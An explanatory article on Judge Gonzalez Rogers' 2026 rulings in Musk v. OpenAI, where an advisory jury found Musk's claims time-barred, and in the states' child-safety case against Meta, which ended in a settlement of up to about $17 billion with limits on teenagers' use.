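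Judges rarely use advisory juries. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury helps make a trial's outcome legitimate, although an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with an appeals court. Gonzalez Rogers used another advisory jury in the Meta trial that August.

Gonzalez Rogers indicated in January that a jury would probably decide the timing question first (The Republic, 2026). A claim filed too late fails however strong it is, so if Musk had missed the deadline, the jury would not need to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. She could not settle the timing question herself before trial because the two sides disagreed about what Musk had known and when. The jurors heard the whole case, but the deadline came first on the verdict form. The form had eight questions,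 according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). If the jurors found both the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims too late, they could skip the remaining questions.

### Counting back from August 2024

A statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a claim, counted from when the claimant knew or should have known of the wrong. Musk sued too late if he knew or should have known of it before a cut-off date, which is the filing date minus the time limit. He added Microsoft to the case three months after suing OpenAI, so Microsoft's cut-off is later.

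| Claim | Filed | Time limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Helping the breach, against Microsoft | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

MLex's summary of the verdict form gives a cut-off of November 2021 for Microsoft and August 2021 for the other defendants. It doesn't mention the August 2022 cut-off for unjust enrichment, which follows from the two-year limit that Gonzalez Rogers applied to that claim in January. FindLaw's account of the verdict also gives two years. Some news reports date the lawsuit to February 2024, when Musk filed an earlier case in a California state court, but Gonzalez Rogers counted from the federal filing.

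Musk said he did not realize what had happened until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he dated to late 2022 or early 2023. Either date would have made all three claims timely. But Altman had sent him a draft of the terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, though that month he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, almost a year before the earliest cut-off, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

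Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him the important parts. In his message about the new company, Altman stressed that investors "should never expect a profit." No evidence suggested that he had told Musk about the profit cap of more than $250 billion or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets. Musk said at trial that he had been busy and had read only the first page of some of the documents he received, according to a Washington Post reporter on PBS. That explanation may have hurt him, because the time limit for suing also starts when a claimant should have known of the claim.

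Musk also wanted to show that he'd had no cause to discover the change sooner, using social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the posts. By his own account, Musk had reached his conclusion and hired lawyers in 2023, so the later posts could not help him.

### What the jury could hear about AI

Musk's lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, as an expert on its risks. OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude him. On March 25, in the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she found him qualified and allowed three of his four opinions: that AI is powerful and transformative, that it carries substantial risks without more work on how to control it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue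 it anyway. She thought these opinions could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

She excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that AI's risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody dealt with them adequately, because of how he supported it. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court. She also excluded the opinion under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities." That rule lets a judge exclude evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice.

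At trial, she cut off Musk's testimony about an AI catastrophe and told his lawyer that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it, was outside the scope of the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. With the jury out of the room, she said there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial." She also called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit company "in the exact space."

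She tried to keep the trial narrow on other subjects too, and used the word "mini-trial" at least four times in the March order to describe what she wanted to avoid. The jury could hear that OpenAI had negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not that neither had objected, because no one from their offices would be at the trial to be cross-examined. She barred questions about Musk's possible ketamine use for lack of evidence, but allowed questions about his trip to the Burning Man festival in 2017, which might show how much attention he had paid to the negotiations with OpenAI. She also found that Musk's damages expert had adequately explained his estimate that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions, and wrote that whether she agreed with it was not the issue.

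### The verdict

On May 18 all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours (about 90 minutes, according to Gold and Delouya of CNN). They answered yes to the two deadline questions and skipped the other six, including those on Microsoft's liability and on OpenAI's defense that Musk himself had acted improperly. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the jury's findings as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

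Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, so she had been "prepared to dismiss it on the spot," according to Law360. She was referring to Musk's claims. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that she would dismiss an appeal on the spot, but a trial judge has no power to dismiss an appeal on its merits. An appeal would still be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts normally leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless they are clearly wrong.

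Musk said that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality," and that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He is right that nobody decided whether Altman and Brockman had misused a charity's assets, so MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) wrongly describes the verdict as a finding that they did not breach a charitable trust. But "technicality" understates his loss, because he had a three-week trial in which he could explain what he had known and when, and the jurors unanimously found that he knew, or should have known, early enough to sue in time.

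Gonzalez Rogers told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52, a judge who uses an advisory jury must set out her own findings of fact and conclusions of law, and the Ninth Circuit would review those rather than the verdict. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said after the trial, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." Musk could argue from this remark that she let the jury make a decision the law required her to make. Written findings that went through the evidence on timing would largely answer that argument.

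The second phase could also affect when Musk can appeal. A party usually can't appeal until the court has decided every claim in a case, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them. In January, the second phase still contained nine antitrust, competition and advertising claims against OpenAI and others, and OpenAI's two counterclaims against Musk.

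## The states' child-safety case against Meta

In 2022, families around the country began suing the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. They claimed that the apps' design made children use them compulsively and damaged their mental health. School districts also sued to recover their spending on the consequences. That October, the national panel sent the federal suits to Gonzalez Rogers as one multidistrict litigation. A coalition of states sued Meta in her court on October 24, 2023, and their case became part of that litigation. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the companies faced more than 3,000 federal suits by August 2026, though the headline of The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) gives a lower count.

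As the MDL judge, Gonzalez Rogers decides motions to end or narrow the claims, oversees the exchange of evidence and rules on which experts may testify. She also manages the bellwether trials, which are early trials of single cases that test the claims and guide settlement of the rest. One ruling can affect thousands of suits, but a case that began in another district normally goes back there for trial unless the parties agree otherwise. The states had sued in her district, so she could try their case herself.

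### Which features the plaintiffs could sue over

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields online companies from liability for what their users post. The companies argued that it also covered the design of their apps. In November 2023, ruling on the families' claims, Gonzalez Rogers asked of each app feature whether a company could fix the alleged defect without changing how it published other people's posts.

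Gonzalez Rogers let the families sue over weak parental controls and age checks, the lack of tools for users to limit their own time, obstacles to deleting an account, and filters that alter a person's appearance. A company could fix all of these and still show the same posts. She barred design claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms, and the failure to set default time limits or block use overnight, because fixing those would change what the companies published or when they published it.

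She took a similar approach to the states' case in October 2024. She let the states claim that Meta's design was unfair to young users, but only based on three kinds of features: filters that alter appearance, tools for limiting time on the apps, and Instagram's option to run multiple accounts. She also let them claim that Meta had deceived the public about the risks.

Meta and TikTok appealed her Section 230 rulings before any trial, and the plaintiffs filed conditional cross-appeals. A party usually has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. One exception is for immunity from suit, which is meant to spare a defendant the litigation itself and would be of little use after a trial. The digital rights group EFF cites government officials' qualified immunity as an example. On August 10, 2026, two days before jury selection in the states' case, the Ninth Circuit dismissed all the appeals.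 Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit," Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote, as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). The judges also refused Meta's request to halt the trial.

The Ninth Circuit therefore did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had read Section 230 correctly. The privacy group EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, made the same point in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Earlier, in August 2025, the court had granted part of the states' petition against an order to hand over documents, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Grants Mandamus Relief Regarding Discovery Order Related To Meta MDL* (2025).

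### The June 2026 ruling

Meta asked for summary judgment on all the states' claims, and the states asked for it on parts of theirs. Gonzalez Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled on June 29 in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She had decided the motion to dismiss in 2024, though some reports mistake the 2026 order for a ruling on that motion. By June 2026 she had internal documents and sworn testimony to consider.

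The states alleged that more than a hundred statements by Meta were deceptive. Meta argued that 95 of them were not made in the course of business and that 62 were "puffery," or too vague to mislead anyone. At a hearing in April, Meta's lawyers could not tell Gonzalez Rogers which statements they meant. The states had not given her a full list either, so she declined to rule on individual statements and ordered the states to identify them before trial.

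Meta's main defense was that "social media addiction" is not a recognized diagnosis, so its denials that its apps were addictive could not be false. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the denials did not mention a diagnosis. A reasonable person could take them to mean that Meta did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively, and there was evidence that it did. A 2019 company presentation described addiction as "common on IG" (Instagram). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had agreed under oath that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users. Neither proves that Meta designed its apps to be addictive, but at this stage the states only had to show a real dispute.

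Meta also claimed a legal protection for people who petition the government, because its executives had made some of the statements to Congress. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument too, because the states had evidence that Meta had spread the same messages to the public, and repeating them to lawmakers did not protect them.

### No parental consent, but perhaps no violation

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. It applies if a service is at least partly directed to children, or if the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's data. To win, the states had to prove that COPPA applied to Meta and that Meta had violated it.

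Gonzalez Rogers granted summary judgment only on the second point. Meta had formally denied the states' assertions, but its own answers showed that it had given no notice to parents, obtained no consent and offered parents no way to review the data. Meta said it could not do these things for children "whom Meta does not know exist." She wrote that the denial "strains credulity," since Meta was explaining why it hadn't complied. The ruling left open whether Meta had to comply.

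She left that question for trial because both sides had evidence. Meta sets a minimum age of 13, and most of its users are adults. The states had an internal document estimating that Facebook had about 5 million US web visitors under 13 each month.

The two sides also disagreed about what Meta knew. When users change their birth date to one that makes them under 13, Meta suspends the account and later deletes it unless they prove their age. The states argued that this showed Meta knew they were children. Meta produced an employee's report that 70% of such accounts seemed to belong to people involved in fraud who were trying to get the evidence deleted. Gonzalez Rogers noted that this did not account for all of them, but still found the issue disputed. She also held that willful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding learning a fact, counted as knowledge. An internal memo from 2020 had warned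 that Meta's approach "incentivizes not knowing" which users were under 13.

Gonzalez Rogers settled one legal question about artificial intelligence in the states' favor. Meta argued that COPPA does not restrict the use of data it collected before it learned that a user was a child. She disagreed, because a company often has to collect some data to find out a user's age, and because the law requires consent for using data as well as collecting it. The parties still disputed whether Meta had trained AI models on these children's data. Meta said it marked such data as not for business use.

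### Six days of trial

Twenty-nine states were plaintiffs, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the lead at trial. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, puts their demand at roughly $200 billion. Much of the relief they sought was equitable, including changes to the apps and disgorgement, which would make Meta give up its profits from any wrongdoing. Meta's lawyers had agreed in May that everything in the case was equitable, so the eight jurors were only advisory.

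Opening statements were on August 18, and Gonzalez Rogers expected the trial to last until early October. In the main testimony, Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower who had worked at Meta, said the company was obsessed with user numbers. He said its internal studies found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

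On August 25 the states called Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and questioned him about "Take a Break," a reminder to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though few teenagers used it. Gonzalez Rogers had allowed claims over time-restriction tools like this one, and it was also relevant to the deception claims. Mosseri defended Meta's record on child safety and privacy, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

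Meta's executives signed a settlement that same day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reported that the parties filed it on August 26 and Gonzalez Rogers approved it within hours as a consent decree. To be approved, a settlement must be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Meta admitted no liability and maintained in that motion that its actions "were reasonable and lawful at all times." Because the trial stopped, nobody decided whether COPPA applied to Meta's apps.

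### What Meta will pay

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) counts 51 attorneys general in the settlement, which also covers states that had sued elsewhere. Calvert counts four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which would make 52, one more than the payment schedule lists.

PPC Land added up the payments in the agreement:

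| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed installments | $11.66 billion |
| The states' investigation and legal costs | $75 million |
| Separate complaints about Facebook data shared with third parties | $459 million |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten further installments, if rivals accept similar terms | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

New Jersey's attorney general announced slightly lower figures of $12.1 billion guaranteed and up to $17.1 billion in all, which match the table without the $75 million for costs. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) also gives $17.1 billion. Meta's figure of about $18 billion is higher than the payment schedule supports.

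Meta owes the extra $5 billion only if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent limits for teenagers, and if any of their owners making more than $10 billion a year in profit also have to pay the states. Meta has nonetheless publicly urged rivals to join, and its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us." Meta has a business reason to want this, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise open TikTok.

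The guaranteed installments come to about $1.17 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate.

### The limits on teenagers

Meta has six months from late August 2026 to make most of the changes. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day across its apps and locked out from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen either limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours, so a teenager can keep watching long videos after reaching the limit. If all three rivals adopt equivalent rules, the limit becomes one hour per app within the same two-hour total, and the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

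Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default, stop them from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer them a feed of posts from accounts they follow, in date order. It has a year to introduce age checks. If it uses another company's method, that method may misclassify as adults no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Meta may use looser targets at first for methods it builds itself.

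Some of these terms probably go beyond what the states could have won on their unfairness claims. Gonzalez Rogers had limited those claims to three kinds of feature, which did not include like counts or personalized feeds. Default time limits and overnight blocks are now the main terms of the decree, but in the families' cases she had held that Section 230 barred claims over their absence. A company can agree to more than a court could order, as long as the terms stay within the general scope of the case.

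An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and report to a committee of attorneys general from both parties, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Only the participating governments and courts can enforce the agreement. Gonzalez Rogers can hold Meta to her decree, as she held Apple to her injunction, but a parent whose child gets around the limits cannot sue under it. Most obligations last ten years, but the two-hour limit and overnight block end after five years unless the rivals join.

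EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) criticizes the deal for leaving in place the "abusive underlying data practices" that it blames for the harm. According to Fortune (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the deal historic but considers it weaker than his state's result against Meta. New Mexico took Meta to trial separately and won about $942 million. New Jersey, which has more than four times as many people, will get at most $752 million. Calvert responds to such complaints by saying that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups.

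### The cases still before her

The settlement does not release claims by individuals, school districts, cities or tribes, and it does not end the suits against TikTok, Snap and Google. The other plaintiffs generally can't use the agreement as evidence. The Meta documents quoted in the June ruling may be more useful to them, because Gonzalez Rogers refused to keep those documents secret as confidential business information.

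She had already rejected one of the defendants' broadest arguments in a bellwether suit by the Breathitt school district in Kentucky. The defendants had argued that plaintiffs must separate the harm caused by the features they can sue over from the harm caused by social media in general. She relied on that decision when she ruled against Meta in June. The defendants can ask the Ninth Circuit to review her reading of Section 230 after a final judgment in one of the remaining cases.
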